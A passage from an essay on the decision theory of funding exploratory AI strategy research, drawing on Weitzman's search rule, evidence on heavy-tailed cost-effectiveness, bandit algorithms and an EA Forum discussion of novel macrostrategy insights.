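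Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, z. It is the value of an option in hand that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping that option and paying to open the box. If there is no delay, z is the value at which the expected excess, multiplied by the chance of a find, equals the cost:

c = p × E[max(X − z, 0)]

Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can rank the boxes without working through every possible order.

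For the Pareto distribution, the equation becomes c = p/z, so z = p/c. If each project has a 0.2 chance of a find and costs 0.02, the funder should keep searching as long as her best option is worth less than 10. With the exponential distribution and the same p and c, she should stop once her best option is worth about 6. If each project cost a tenth as much, the Pareto stopping point would rise to 100 and the exponential one only to about 10.6.

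If Pandora had an unlimited supply of identical boxes, the reservation price z would also be the expected value of the whole search, net of its costs. In the Pareto case, one project in five finds anything, and one find in a hundred is worth more than 10, so a funder who follows the rule buys 500 projects on average. These cost 10 in total on average, and the option she finally takes is worth 20 on average, so the expected net value is 10.

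The value of one project is therefore very different from the value of a programme. If her best option is worth 9, the next project has an expected net gain of only 0.2/9 − 0.02, or about 0.002. An unlimited programme is worth 10 − 9 = 1. If she can run only 20 projects, they are worth about 0.04 in total. By following the rule, she would correctly run the next project in all these cases, but the gain may be too small to justify her attention unless she can continue for a long time.

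Weitzman's rule also affects which projects should come first. In his example, a research department can develop either of two technologies and will use only the better one. The alpha process saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, costs 15 to develop and takes one period. The omega process saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs 20 and takes two periods. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, alpha is worth 55.5 by itself and omega only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The rule gives this order because omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56.

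Omega goes first because if it saves 240, the department need not pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example with two boxes, in which a searcher who opens the safer-looking box first will open the other one whatever she finds. Weitzman concludes that unlikely but very valuable prospects are good candidates for early investigation. For a funder of AI strategy research, this favours starting with such long shots, even when a modest line of research has the higher expected value.

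The advantage is small in his example, and it depends on the department being free to try both. If it can develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Weitzman shows more generally that his rule can give the wrong order when Pandora may open only some of the boxes. He also assumes that the rewards are independent. If opening one box reveals something about the others, as strategic findings often would, he expects it to be worth opening sooner, but there is then no simple rule for how much sooner. (Bandit methods, the subject of the next section, deal with learning from earlier trials.)

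Pandora also knows every distribution exactly, but a funder of exploratory research does not. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, relaxed this assumption and found that a reservation-price rule is still optimal for many ways of learning about the distributions during the search. But the funder would learn slowly about the tails, which are the part that matters, so she needs evidence about them from somewhere else. The best of ten finds averages 5.7 under one of the distributions above and 5.9 under the other, so it would hardly help her tell which one she was drawing from.

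### How unequal are options where someone has measured them?

The best-known evidence comes from global health. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank report that compared the cost-effectiveness of about a hundred interventions. He found that the best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people in effective altruism, looked for the same pattern in other fields in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). It compared the average of the top 2.5 per cent of interventions with the median and the mean. The last two rows of this table give the same ratios for the two invented distributions.

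| Field | Number of interventions | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, developing countries | 107 | 52 | 11 |
| Public health, UK | about 200 | 120 | 15 |
| Social policy, US (beneficial programmes only) | about 300 | 68 | 16 |
| Education, low- and middle-income countries | 41 | 220 | 20 |
| Climate change | about 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Education, UK | few | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| *Pareto example* | | 8.9 | 6.3 |
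| *Exponential example* | | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Apart from UK education, every field shows more spread than the Pareto example. The results from the smaller datasets are fragile, though, because 2.5 per cent of 41 interventions is only one intervention. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance*, a post in the same literature, finds that the best interventions in education, health and climate roughly follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto, but that the data can't rule out other skewed distributions such as the lognormal, which has a thinner tail at the extreme.

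80,000 Hours thinks these figures overstate the real differences. Cost-effectiveness estimates contain large errors, and the top-ranked interventions tend to be those whose errors made them look better. In the 2006 health data, insecticide-treated bednets were estimated to prevent the loss of 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimates imply about 6, although bednets were still among the best options GiveWell knew of. After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5 per cent of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and probably nearer 3. Tomasik is more sceptical, and suspects in an essay reposted on the EA Forum that charities within one field differ by a factor of less than about 5 in expected marginal cost-effectiveness.

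Both invented distributions fall inside the corrected range, at 6.3 and 4.7, but a search at b = 10 is worth seven times as much under one as under the other. So knowing that the best existing options are several times better than average isn't enough to work out how much better an undiscovered option might be.

Software testing offers better data on tails, because firms try many new ideas and measure the results in the same way each time. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each of which compared users who were shown a change with users who were not. The average experiment involved about 20 million users. The main measure was the proportion of searches in which people found what they wanted. The average change was almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.063 per cent, but the best experiment improved the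 measure by 1.525 per cent, about 24 standard deviations. Engineers found it very hard to predict which ideas would do well. In a later version of the research, quoted in the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2 per cent of ideas produced 74.8 per cent of the historical gains.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports a tail exponent of about 1.31 for Bing's A/B tests and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. At that exponent, making the current best option ten times better only halves the expected improvement from a new find. At an exponent of 2, it would cut the expected improvement to a tenth. If the value of AI strategy options had a similarly fat tail, a funder would have good reason to keep searching even with excellent options in hand.

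The tail also affects how thoroughly to examine each idea. Azevedo and colleagues show that when the exponent is below 3, a firm should run small tests on all its ideas, because even a small test will reveal the few enormous successes. When it is above 3 and test subjects are scarce, the firm should choose a few ideas and test them thoroughly. A funder who believes in heavy tails might therefore pay for many short investigations instead of a few long ones. That works only if researchers can recognise an outstanding strategy after a short investigation. Judging whether a policy would make advanced AI safer is much harder than counting successful web searches.

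### Does the evidence carry over to AI strategy?

None of these datasets covers AI strategy, and building one that did would be hard because most of the outcomes are still in the future and each happens only once. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to very different settings, such as anti-poverty programmes.

There is some reason to expect heavy tails anyway, because how much a strategy achieves depends on several factors multiplied together, such as the size of the problem, the share of it the strategy could solve and the chance of adoption. Products of several varying factors tend to be heavily skewed. The health and education data also leave out most research and advocacy, because trials can seldom measure them, and 80,000 Hours argues that many of philanthropy's greatest successes came from such work. It guesses that including this work would widen the spread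 by another factor of 2 to 10, but it bases that mostly on an impression of other people's estimates. It also thinks problem areas differ more than the interventions within them, often by a factor of a hundred or more. If so, exploratory research that can point to a neglected problem has a longer upper tail than research confined to one problem.

But the funder has to choose before she knows how a strategy will turn out. 80,000 Hours gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket, and one wins. Their winnings are as unequal as they could be, but all the tickets were worth the same when they were bought. The X in the formula is a strategy's expected value when the funder decides whether to adopt it, so it corresponds to what a ticket is worth when it is bought. AI strategies may differ enormously in what they eventually achieve, but if nobody can tell beforehand which will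 succeed, their expected values will differ much less. Bing's engineers couldn't predict which ideas would succeed either, but they could find out from an experiment that usually took a week or two.

The benefits also have a ceiling, because no strategy can remove more than all of the risk. If the total risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the best current strategy would reduce it by one percentage point, a new strategy can be at most ten times as good. Capping the Pareto distribution at a value u lowers the expected excess from 1/b to 1/b − 1/u, where b is the value of the best current strategy. With b at 10, the tenfold limit is a cap of 100, which removes only a tenth of the excess. A cap of 20 would remove half. So the ceiling is a serious objection only if you think existing strategies already deal with much of the risk.

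I would not put much weight on any particular exponent. But the evidence makes a heavy tail plausible enough that a funder should at least calculate the value of a search under both a heavy tail and a thin one, and compare the results.

### Options that run out of room

So far, X and b have been the total values of rival options. Funders more often think in terms of value per dollar, and then the amount of money that a discovery could move becomes important. Suppose a project costs r dollars, which would otherwise have gone to the best current option at b per dollar. If the project finds something better, it redirects M dollars. It is worth buying if:

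p × M × (expected excess per dollar) > b × r

With b at 10 and p at 0.2, the Pareto project breaks even when M is 500 times r, and the exponential project when M is about 3,700 times r. To break even, a $100,000 project would therefore need to be able to redirect $50 million in the Pareto case and about $370 million in the exponential case. M can include other people's money if they would also follow the finding, so a small funder may be able to justify research that she couldn't justify on her own budget alone.

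A good option may be able to absorb much less money than that. If whatever the $100,000 project finds can absorb only $5 million, the project returns a tenth of what it costs, even with the heavy tail. The best options are also the most likely to be fully funded already. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the health data, but 80,000 Hours notes that the Gates Foundation and international agencies had taken almost all the opportunities to fund it. In AI strategy, an excellent option might need three well-placed people and very little money.

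Limited room in the *existing* options has the opposite effect. Suppose the funder has $100 million. Her best option returns 10 per dollar but can take only $60 million, so the other $40 million goes to an option that returns 4. A new option that returns 8 would be worthless to her if the best one had unlimited room. Here it can replace the weaker one, which adds 4 per dollar on up to $40 million. A new option has to beat only the worst one she is funding, so the relevant b is 4.

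At a b of 4, the expected excess is 0.25 for the Pareto and 0.27 for the exponential. The research money also comes out of the weaker option, so the Pareto search breaks even when it can redirect about 80 times its cost, down from 500, and the exponential search when it can redirect about 74 times its cost, down from 3,700. Filling up the best option therefore makes both searches far more attractive and removes the Pareto's advantage over the exponential.

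Weitzman's assumption that the searcher keeps only one reward also fails here. If the first find absorbs $15 million, a second that returns 7 per dollar is still worth having, because $25 million remains in the option that returns 4. A funder in that position should value a search by all the finds that would enter her portfolio, considering both how much money each can absorb and how much it returns per dollar.

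## Do exploration bonuses apply to options not yet on the list?

Weitzman's Pandora knows the odds for every box before she opens any of them, but a funder usually has to learn the odds from her own grants. Each grant therefore produces a benefit and also gives her evidence about how good that kind of grant is. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and with each coin she must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one she knows less about. The options in any bandit problem are called arms.

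Many solutions use an exploration bonus, an amount that the decision-maker adds to an option's estimated payoff because she knows little about it. The standard formula does not work for the options that exploratory research looks for, although one might expect them to earn the largest bonus because nobody knows anything about them. A funder can add a bonus for searching instead, but she then has to make an assumption about how often searches succeed.

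### How the bonus works

The best-known version is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It applies when every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Before each round, the decision-maker calculates an index for every option:

index = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of rounds in which she chose this option. She then picks the option with the highest index.

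Suppose a funder has made 100 grants across three programmes, scoring each grant 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

| Programme | Grants | Share that succeeded | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | 64 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Workshops | 32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Prizes | 4 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.77 |

If she follows the rule, her next grant goes to prizes, which have the worst record. If prizes continue to succeed about one time in four, she returns to fellowships after about ten more grants.

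The index is a deliberately optimistic estimate of an option's true average. For a given number of trials, the chance that the true average is higher than the index is at most 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million when t is 100. So the option with the highest index is either good or too little tested to judge. If it is bad, further trials will soon lower its index.

Researchers judge such rules by their regret, which is how much less the decision-maker earns than if she had always chosen the best option. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* credits Lai and Robbins with showing that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves that simple rules can achieve this rate at every stage, not just in the very long run. Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm.

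The Gittins index is a more exact solution for someone who discounts future payoffs at a constant rate and whose options are independent of one another. An option's Gittins index is the guaranteed payoff per round that would leave her indifferent between taking it and trying the option, if she could switch to the guaranteed payoff at any time. *The Gittins Index* (2025) introduces the index through Pandora's boxes, and Weitzman's reservation price is a special case of it.

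Suppose an untried option is equally likely to pay 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and she discounts each round by a factor of 0.9. One trial reveals which. If it pays 1, she keeps choosing it forever, which is worth 10 in total. If it pays 0, she gets nothing that round and takes the guaranteed payoff from then on. Trying the option is exactly as good as taking the guaranteed payoff from the start when that payoff is 0.91 per round. The option's average payoff is only 0.5, so the chance to learn from it is worth a bonus of 0.41. If there were only one round, the bonus would be 0, because she could not use what she learned.

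### Askell's case for the less-tested option

In *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell applies similar reasoning to charity. She compares a coin nobody has tested with one that has been flipped a million times and landed heads about half the time. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.5 for both, but five heads in a row would change your estimate for the untested coin and hardly affect your estimate for the other. Askell calls the estimate for the well-tested coin more resilient. Research is more valuable where estimates are less resilient, because the results are more likely to change them.

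In Askell's main example, a doctor can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. Drugs A and B each cure one of the diseases and do nothing for the other, so on average either adds 5 years of life. Many trials support these figures. Drug C has had only one trial, and Askell supposes it is equally likely to add 2 years or 10, an average of 6. Each treatment costs $100, and a conclusive trial of Drug C would cost $5,000.

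Without the trial, the doctor prescribes Drug C and adds an average of 6 years of life per patient. With it, she switches to A or B if C turns out to be weak, so she has an even chance of adding 5 years or 10 years per patient, an average of 7.5. The trial adds 1.5 years for every later patient. The money spent on it could have paid for 50 treatments, which would have added 300 years of life, so the trial is worth running if it will guide the treatment of more than 200 later patients. (Askell gives a threshold of 2,000, but 200 follows from her figures.) Another trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing.

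Askell concludes that when two interventions have equal expected value, a funder should generally prefer the one with less evidence behind it, though many people's instinct is the opposite. She quotes a 2016 post in which GiveWell worried that explicit expected-value calculations don't penalise wild guesses. Her conclusion applies only if the expected values are equal after the funder has marked down the poorly supported estimate. In her example, the single trial of Drug C showed a very large benefit, and the doctor's scepticism about new drugs brought her estimate down to 6 years. A funder who skipped that step would favour whichever intervention's benefit had been most overestimated.

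The argument also depends on somebody using the result. In a summary of her later chapter, *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019), Askell gives the less-tested option's value "for future investment decisions" as the reason to prefer it. If the doctor has only one patient left, or if nobody records how the patients do, Drug C has no informational advantage. Askell's 2017 talk lists conditions that make exploring especially worthwhile: the intervention's direct value is very uncertain, there are many chances to use the answer, and getting it takes few resources and causes little harm through delay.

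All the drugs in Askell's example are already listed as options. We have no estimate of the expected value of a drug nobody has thought of, so we can't compare it with the others or judge how resilient the estimate is. But her argument does apply to searching for new options, because "pay for exploratory research" is itself a listed option with an uncertain payoff.

Suppose a new kind of exploratory project has a 50% chance of being productive, meaning that a fifth of attempts succeed, and a 50% chance of never finding anything. If each find is worth 30, one attempt is worth 3 on average. A well-understood alternative is also worth 3, and the funder has ten more grants to make afterwards. If the attempt succeeds, which has a 0.1 chance, she knows the method is productive and uses it for all ten grants, gaining an extra 3 on average from each, or 30 in total. If it fails, she goes back to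 the alternative. The attempt is therefore worth 3 directly, plus 0.1 × 30 = 3 for what she learns about the method. If she had no later grants to make, it would be worth only the direct 3.

### What the formula does with an untried option

The upper-confidence-bound formula divides by n, which is 0 for an untried option. The usual convention is to treat 1/0 as infinity, so an untried option ranks above every option already tried, and the decision-maker has to try each one once before their average results can affect her choice. This does little harm when she has ten options and a thousand rounds. When options outnumber rounds, she would never choose the same option twice. Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008) remark in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* that it makes no sense to use the rule in that case. A funder who followed it and treated AI strategy as an endless supply of untried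 options would have to back a new one every year and could never build on one that had worked.

A funder can't choose an unlisted option, even with an infinite exploration bonus. At most, the funder can pay someone to look for one, and the formula has no term for the chance that the search succeeds.

The formula also needs a known upper limit on payoffs. Suppose most strategies are worth about 2, but the best conceivable one is worth 1,000. To use the formula, the funder divides every payoff by 1,000. An option that has received 64 of 100 trials still gets a bonus of 0.38, or 380 in the original units, so differences between ordinary options no longer affect her choice. The heavy-tailed distributions discussed earlier have no upper limit.

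The infinity arises because the rule relies only on past results, and an untried option has none. The Gittins index stays finite because it starts from a probability distribution over the option's possible rewards. The fixes that follow also supply an assumption where results are missing.

### Bandits with infinitely many arms

Wang and colleagues separate two activities that are usually both called "exploration". Discovery means trying an arm for the first time, while sampling means trying a known arm again to learn more about its average payoff. In their example, a route planner can use a road that has worked well, test one she has seldom used, or look for one she has never used.

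The worthwhile amount of discovery depends on how common good arms are. In *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) assume that each arm has a fixed chance of success and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants as few failures as possible over n rounds.

Suppose she tries c arms once each and can then somehow tell which is best. About half the first trials fail, giving c/2 failures. The best of c arms fails with an average probability of 1/(c + 1), so using it for the remaining rounds adds about n/(c + 1) failures. The total is smallest when c is about √(2n). For n = 10,000 rounds, that means trying 141 arms, with about 70 failures from the first trials and another 70 from using the best arm, for a failure rate of 1.4 per cent. No strategy can do better in the long run, because a real decision-maker can't identify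 the best arm from one trial each.

Berry and colleagues found strategies that come close. In one, she drops each arm at its first failure unless it has already succeeded √n times in a row, in which case she keeps it for good. If she has tried √n arms without such a run, she goes back to the one with the best record. Over n = 10,000 rounds, this means she looks for a run of 100 successes and tries at most 100 arms. Her failure rate is no more than 2 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent if she dropped every arm at its first failure.

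Wang and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that the chance of a new arm falling within a small distance ε of the best possible payoff is roughly proportional to ε^β. A higher β means near-best arms are rarer. When β is at least 1, the decision-maker should try about n^(β/(1+β)) arms. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only rough sizes.

| β | Chance that a new arm is within 0.1 of the best | Arms to try in 10,000 rounds |
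|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 460 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

When good options are rarer, it is worth trying more new ones if there is time to use the good ones found. The unavoidable loss grows at the same rate as the number of options tried, because most new options are poor and trying each one takes at least one round.

If she doesn't know how many rounds she will have, she can add a new arm in any round t when she has tried fewer than t^(β/(1+β)). When β is 1, this gives 10 arms after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. About one round in 20 goes to a new arm around round 100, and about one in 200 around round 10,000. This schedule replaces the infinite bonus. She never stops trying new arms, but they take up a shrinking share of her effort.

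Wang and colleagues also found that the bonus on known arms can be much smaller when good arms are plentiful. In an ordinary bandit problem, a decision-maker who gives up on the best arm after a few unlucky trials may lose a lot, but with an endless supply of arms she can find another nearly as good. A funder who thinks good strategies are easy to find likewise has less reason to keep retesting disappointing ones.

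These results count the payoff in every round, but a funder may care only about the strategy she finally backs. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko) studies that case. The decision-maker wants to sample enough arms to include a good one, but few enough that she can tell which one it is. A research programme that leads to one large decision has the same difficulty.

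Both papers assume that the arms are independent draws from the same distribution, which is as doubtful for strategic options here as in Weitzman's model. Berry and colleagues also assume, as Weitzman does, that the decision-maker knows the distribution. They set aside the harder case, which the exploratory funder faces, in which she has to learn the distribution from the arms she tries. Finally, both papers assume that there is always a new arm to pull, so their models allow for a disappointing discovery but not for a search that finds nothing.

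### Searching as an action

In the model with an "explore" action mentioned earlier, from *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), searches can fail. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of repeated choice. In each round the decision-maker is in some state, such as a position in a game. She chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on her current state and action.

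In this version, the decision-maker is aware of only some of the actions, and exploring leaves her in the same state but may reveal another action. The chance that it does is the discovery probability D(j,t), where j is the number of actions still to find and t − 1 is the number of searches that have already failed. Having more actions left to find never lowers this probability.

How a failed search changes the chance that the next one succeeds depends on the kind of search. When someone feels for the power button on a new phone, each failure raises the chance, because there is less surface left to check. If she tests possibilities at random, the chance stays the same. When a mathematician looks for a proof, Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall, because each failure makes her doubt that a proof exists.

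They ask whether she can learn to play near-optimally. She can if, for any margin and any probability short of certainty, her long-run average reward eventually comes within that margin of what a fully informed player could earn in the same time, with at least that probability.

Suppose there is one state and just one undiscovered action, which she knows is better than anything she has. If search number t succeeds with probability 1/(t+1)², her first search has a 1/4 chance, her second 1/9 and her third 1/16. The probability that she has found nothing after t searches is:

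(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance that she still hasn't found the missing action is 0.55 after ten searches and 0.505 after a hundred. It never falls below a half, so she finds the action at most half the time, even if she searches forever. She knows exactly what the action is worth, but this doesn't help her find it. If her current action yields 10 and the missing one yields 40, no strategy gives her an expected average above 25.

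The general theorem depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) and so on, where D(1,t) is the probability that search t finds the missing action when only one is left to find. If the sum is finite and no single search is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal play whenever a missing action might beat the known ones. If the sum is infinite, such a method exists. (With only one state, the impossibility result uses D(j,t), where j is the actual number of missing actions, which makes no difference when just one is missing.) The inverse squares above add up to about 0.64, so no method can give that guarantee with that search. With a chance of 1/(t+1) instead, the sum is infinite, and the probability of having found nothing after t searches is also 1/(t+1), which shrinks towards zero.

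Halpern and colleagues reach near-optimal play by adapting the RMAX algorithm, which Brafman and Tennenholtz designed for players who know all their actions. RMAX treats every action it hasn't tested enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, so the player tries such actions until she has measured them, much as she would with an exploration bonus. The adapted version, URMAX, treats "explore" the same way. Once she has explored often enough in a state, the algorithm sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so she stops.

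URMAX doesn't require the player to know how many actions exist or how good the best one is. She starts with low guesses for both and raises them over time. Between revisions, she uses her best current plan long enough to keep her average reward high.

Not knowing how many actions are missing would matter if a larger number made each one harder to find. Halpern and colleagues consider such a case, D(j,t) = 1/(t+j). If she knows that at most 10 actions are missing, 990 searches reduce the chance of having found none to at most 1 per cent. Without such a limit, there might be nine times as many missing actions as searches she has made, and she would then have a 90 per cent chance of having found none. They think this pattern would be strange, and their main results exclude it.

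### How long should someone search?

URMAX limits exploring to K₀ searches per state. K₀ is the smallest number of searches whose discovery probabilities, when one action is missing, add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure for the whole procedure. With one state and δ = 0.01, the total must reach ln 400, or about 5.99. If an action is missing, K₀ searches have at least a 99.75 per cent chance of finding one.

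The table shows the chance of finding a single missing action under three patterns.

| Chance that search number t succeeds | Found after 1 search | After 10 | After 100 | K₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every time | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.994 | 120 |
| 1/(t+1) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.990 | about 610 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.495 | none |

K₀ searches are enough, but fewer would also work. By direct calculation, 117 searches reach 99.75 per cent in the first row and 399 reach it in the second.

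An infinite sum guarantees eventual success, but it may come too late to matter. Halpern and colleagues show that the time needed becomes exponential if the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm. For instance, if the sum after T searches is ln(ln T + 1), the number of searches needed, K₀, would be about 10 to the power 173.

But a funder shouldn't reject a search just because its sum is finite. Ten searches in the last row of the table together have a 0.45 chance of success, slightly better than ten at a constant 0.05. If a find would take her from 10 to 40, those ten searches are worth 13.6 before costs, even though no amount of further searching could make success likely. The theorem is about approaching the best possible result in the long run, whereas a funder with a limited budget mostly needs to know how the early searches will go.

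K₀ also leaves out the cost of searching, because a fixed number of searches has no effect on the average reward over an endless future. Including this cost can make a sensible search much shorter. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a better option exists, and that if it does, each search has a 0.05 chance of finding it. A search costs 0.5 and a find is worth 30. After 14 failures, the probability that the option exists has fallen to about 0.33. The next search is then worth 0.33 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.49, less than it costs, so she should stop after 14 searches instead of 120.

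In this example her overall chance of success falls from 0.025 on the first search to 0.016 after 14 failures, although D, the chance of success if there is something to find, stays at 0.05. A run of disappointing projects can therefore mean either that the remaining options are hard to find or that there are none left. A better way of searching might help in the first case but would waste money in the second.

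Halpern and colleagues use a single explore action but note that it might make sense to have several. A funder could list workshops, independent generalists and teams that criticise existing plans as different ways of searching, and record what each finds. She could then, in principle, use the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose among these named options. In practice, the bonus would be too large when finds are rare. The discovery probabilities she wants to compare are about 0.05, and the bonus for a method would fall to that size only after some 7,400 trials of it out of 10,000 in total. She would do better to start from a rough probability distribution for each method, as in the earlier example of a project that might be productive or barren.

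She could also ask someone who knows more. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that discovers missing actions and considerations with the help of an expert, who steps in when the learner has been doing badly. The paper compares the expert to a senior pharmacologist who objects to a prescription because of a genetic trait the prescriber had never heard of. The learner converges to near-optimal behaviour, and does so faster if it keeps what it has already learned when it discovers a new possibility. But the paper assumes that the expert knows the true decision problem, cooperates and makes no mistakes. Nobody can play that role for AI strategy as a whole, although a specialist in arms control or chip manufacturing might for some part of it.

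### Which assumptions fail for AI strategy?

The guarantees for RMAX and URMAX depend on repetition. Even with one state, rewards no higher than 1 and a margin of 0.1, URMAX must play an action at least 64,001 times before treating it as known. A government may negotiate a treaty on advanced AI only once or twice, and under conditions that won't recur.

Feedback is also much slower than in the models. A bandit player sees her payoff before the next round, but a funder may not learn whether a strategy made the arrival of advanced AI safer until after advanced AI has arrived, and perhaps not even then. Until then, the funder must rely on signs such as whether informed people found the argument convincing. She can learn from those signs only to the extent that they track the result she cares about.

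The models also assume that she can recover from mistakes. Berry and colleagues observe that when the horizon is infinite, any finite amount of exploring can be made up for later. Halpern and colleagues build this assumption into their decision process with unawareness by scoring a plan on its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is an inescapable catastrophe with a reward of 0, every plan scores 0. Every method then counts as near-optimal, including one that leads to the catastrophe, so the guarantee of near-optimality is meaningless. Optimism about untested actions makes RMAX and the upper-confidence-bound rule efficient, but it would be reckless for a strategy that might cause such an outcome.

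These failures affect trying out strategies more than looking for them. Exploring in the model leaves the state unchanged, and a paper describing a new option likewise commits nobody to it. A funder can make many exploratory grants and usually see within a year or two whether each one found something new. If a grant finds nothing new, she loses the money and the researcher's time. AI strategy therefore has a plausible counterpart to the discovery probability, but not to the 64,001 test plays.

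But Halpern and colleagues count only useful actions as discoveries. A video game player can test whether a new move does anything, but a funder has to judge a new strategy mostly by argument, so a record of past finds will include some that were novel but no better than existing ones. If a search has a 0.05 chance of finding something new and only one find in five is an improvement, she should use a discovery probability of 0.01, which raises K₀ from 120 searches to 600.

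## How often has AI strategy research found something new?

A funder who wants to estimate the probability of discovery from experience needs a record of what earlier searches found, and that record is thin for AI strategy. In a draft list of crucial questions for people trying to improve the long-term future, Aird leaves open how often researchers have discovered new risks, interventions and causes, how that rate is changing, and what anyone can infer from it. The nearest thing to an answer is an EA Forum discussion that Max Daniel started in August 2020 with *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, in which he asked what the field had found since 2015.

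Macrostrategy is research on how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. It is broader than AI strategy, but the two overlap a lot, and many of the suggestions people made were about AI.

### The 2020 discussion

Daniel set a high bar by counting only insights that were both novel and major. Novel meant that nobody had found the insight before 2015, so the spread of an older idea didn't count. He illustrated "major" with examples from before 2015: longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now), the claim that human activity poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with results that may not be close to the best possible by default. He thought the unilateralist's curse was borderline. The curse is that when any one of several people can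 act alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone, so harmful actions happen too often.

Tobias Baumann answered that nothing found since 2015 met this bar. He still thought the research had been worth doing, because most of its value lay in many smaller insights and in refining and spreading ideas that weren't strictly new. For example, effective altruists were considering a much wider range of causes than in 2015. Their views on AI had also moved away from a narrow focus on the picture associated with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He considered this a major change, but it wasn't a single insight, and critics had made many of the same points before 2015.

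Lukas Gloor's candidates were reducing long-term risks from malevolent people and developing strategies for peaceful bargaining. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested paying extra attention to risks that arrive unexpectedly early, because only people working now can deal with those. Daniel later listed ten more suggestions from private conversations, including the importance of building a field of AI policy. He doubted most of them, usually because he thought the idea was older or looked more like a chief executive's strategic decision than a research finding. He thought the closest to a counterexample was the "Long Reflection", the proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do with the future, but he wasn't sure the proposal made sense. In November 2020 he agreed with Baumann that the count was probably zero.

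People disagreed more about what a count of zero meant. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, called "major insights" a somewhat loaded framing, because it implies that only ideas that overturn big-picture conclusions count as significant progress. Researchers had since analysed when advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might then improve, and whether donors should give now or later. This work wasn't definitive, but she found it useful in deciding where Open Philanthropy's money should go. Her testimony is relevant because she worked for a funder, though she didn't name a grant that the work had changed.

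Stefan Schubert thought the shortage of recent insights reflected well on the early researchers, who had quickly found most of the major ones. Another participant suggested that researchers in this field had less training and experience than those in most academic fields. Schubert's explanation is less encouraging for a funder because it implies that there is less left to find. If the problem is inexperience, better-trained researchers might still find what others had missed.

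A participant called Khorton raised a different objection, that Daniel's own examples may not have come from this kind of research. Khorton thought economists had promoted the comparison between AI and an industrial revolution. Daniel replied that economists usually have a much smaller change in mind, and that concern about AI on the larger scale goes back to I. J. Good in 1965, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and Alan Turing in 1951. This answers the point about economists, but it also means that at least one of his benchmark finds came from mathematicians, decades before anyone called such work macrostrategy.

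### How old is a new idea?

Many of the candidates turned out not to be new, and novelty is hard to judge. Patient philanthropy, for example, gives donors the option of investing money now to give more later. But Baumann pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had written about it in 2011 and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably practised it in 1790. Michael Dickens traced the underlying theory to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving.

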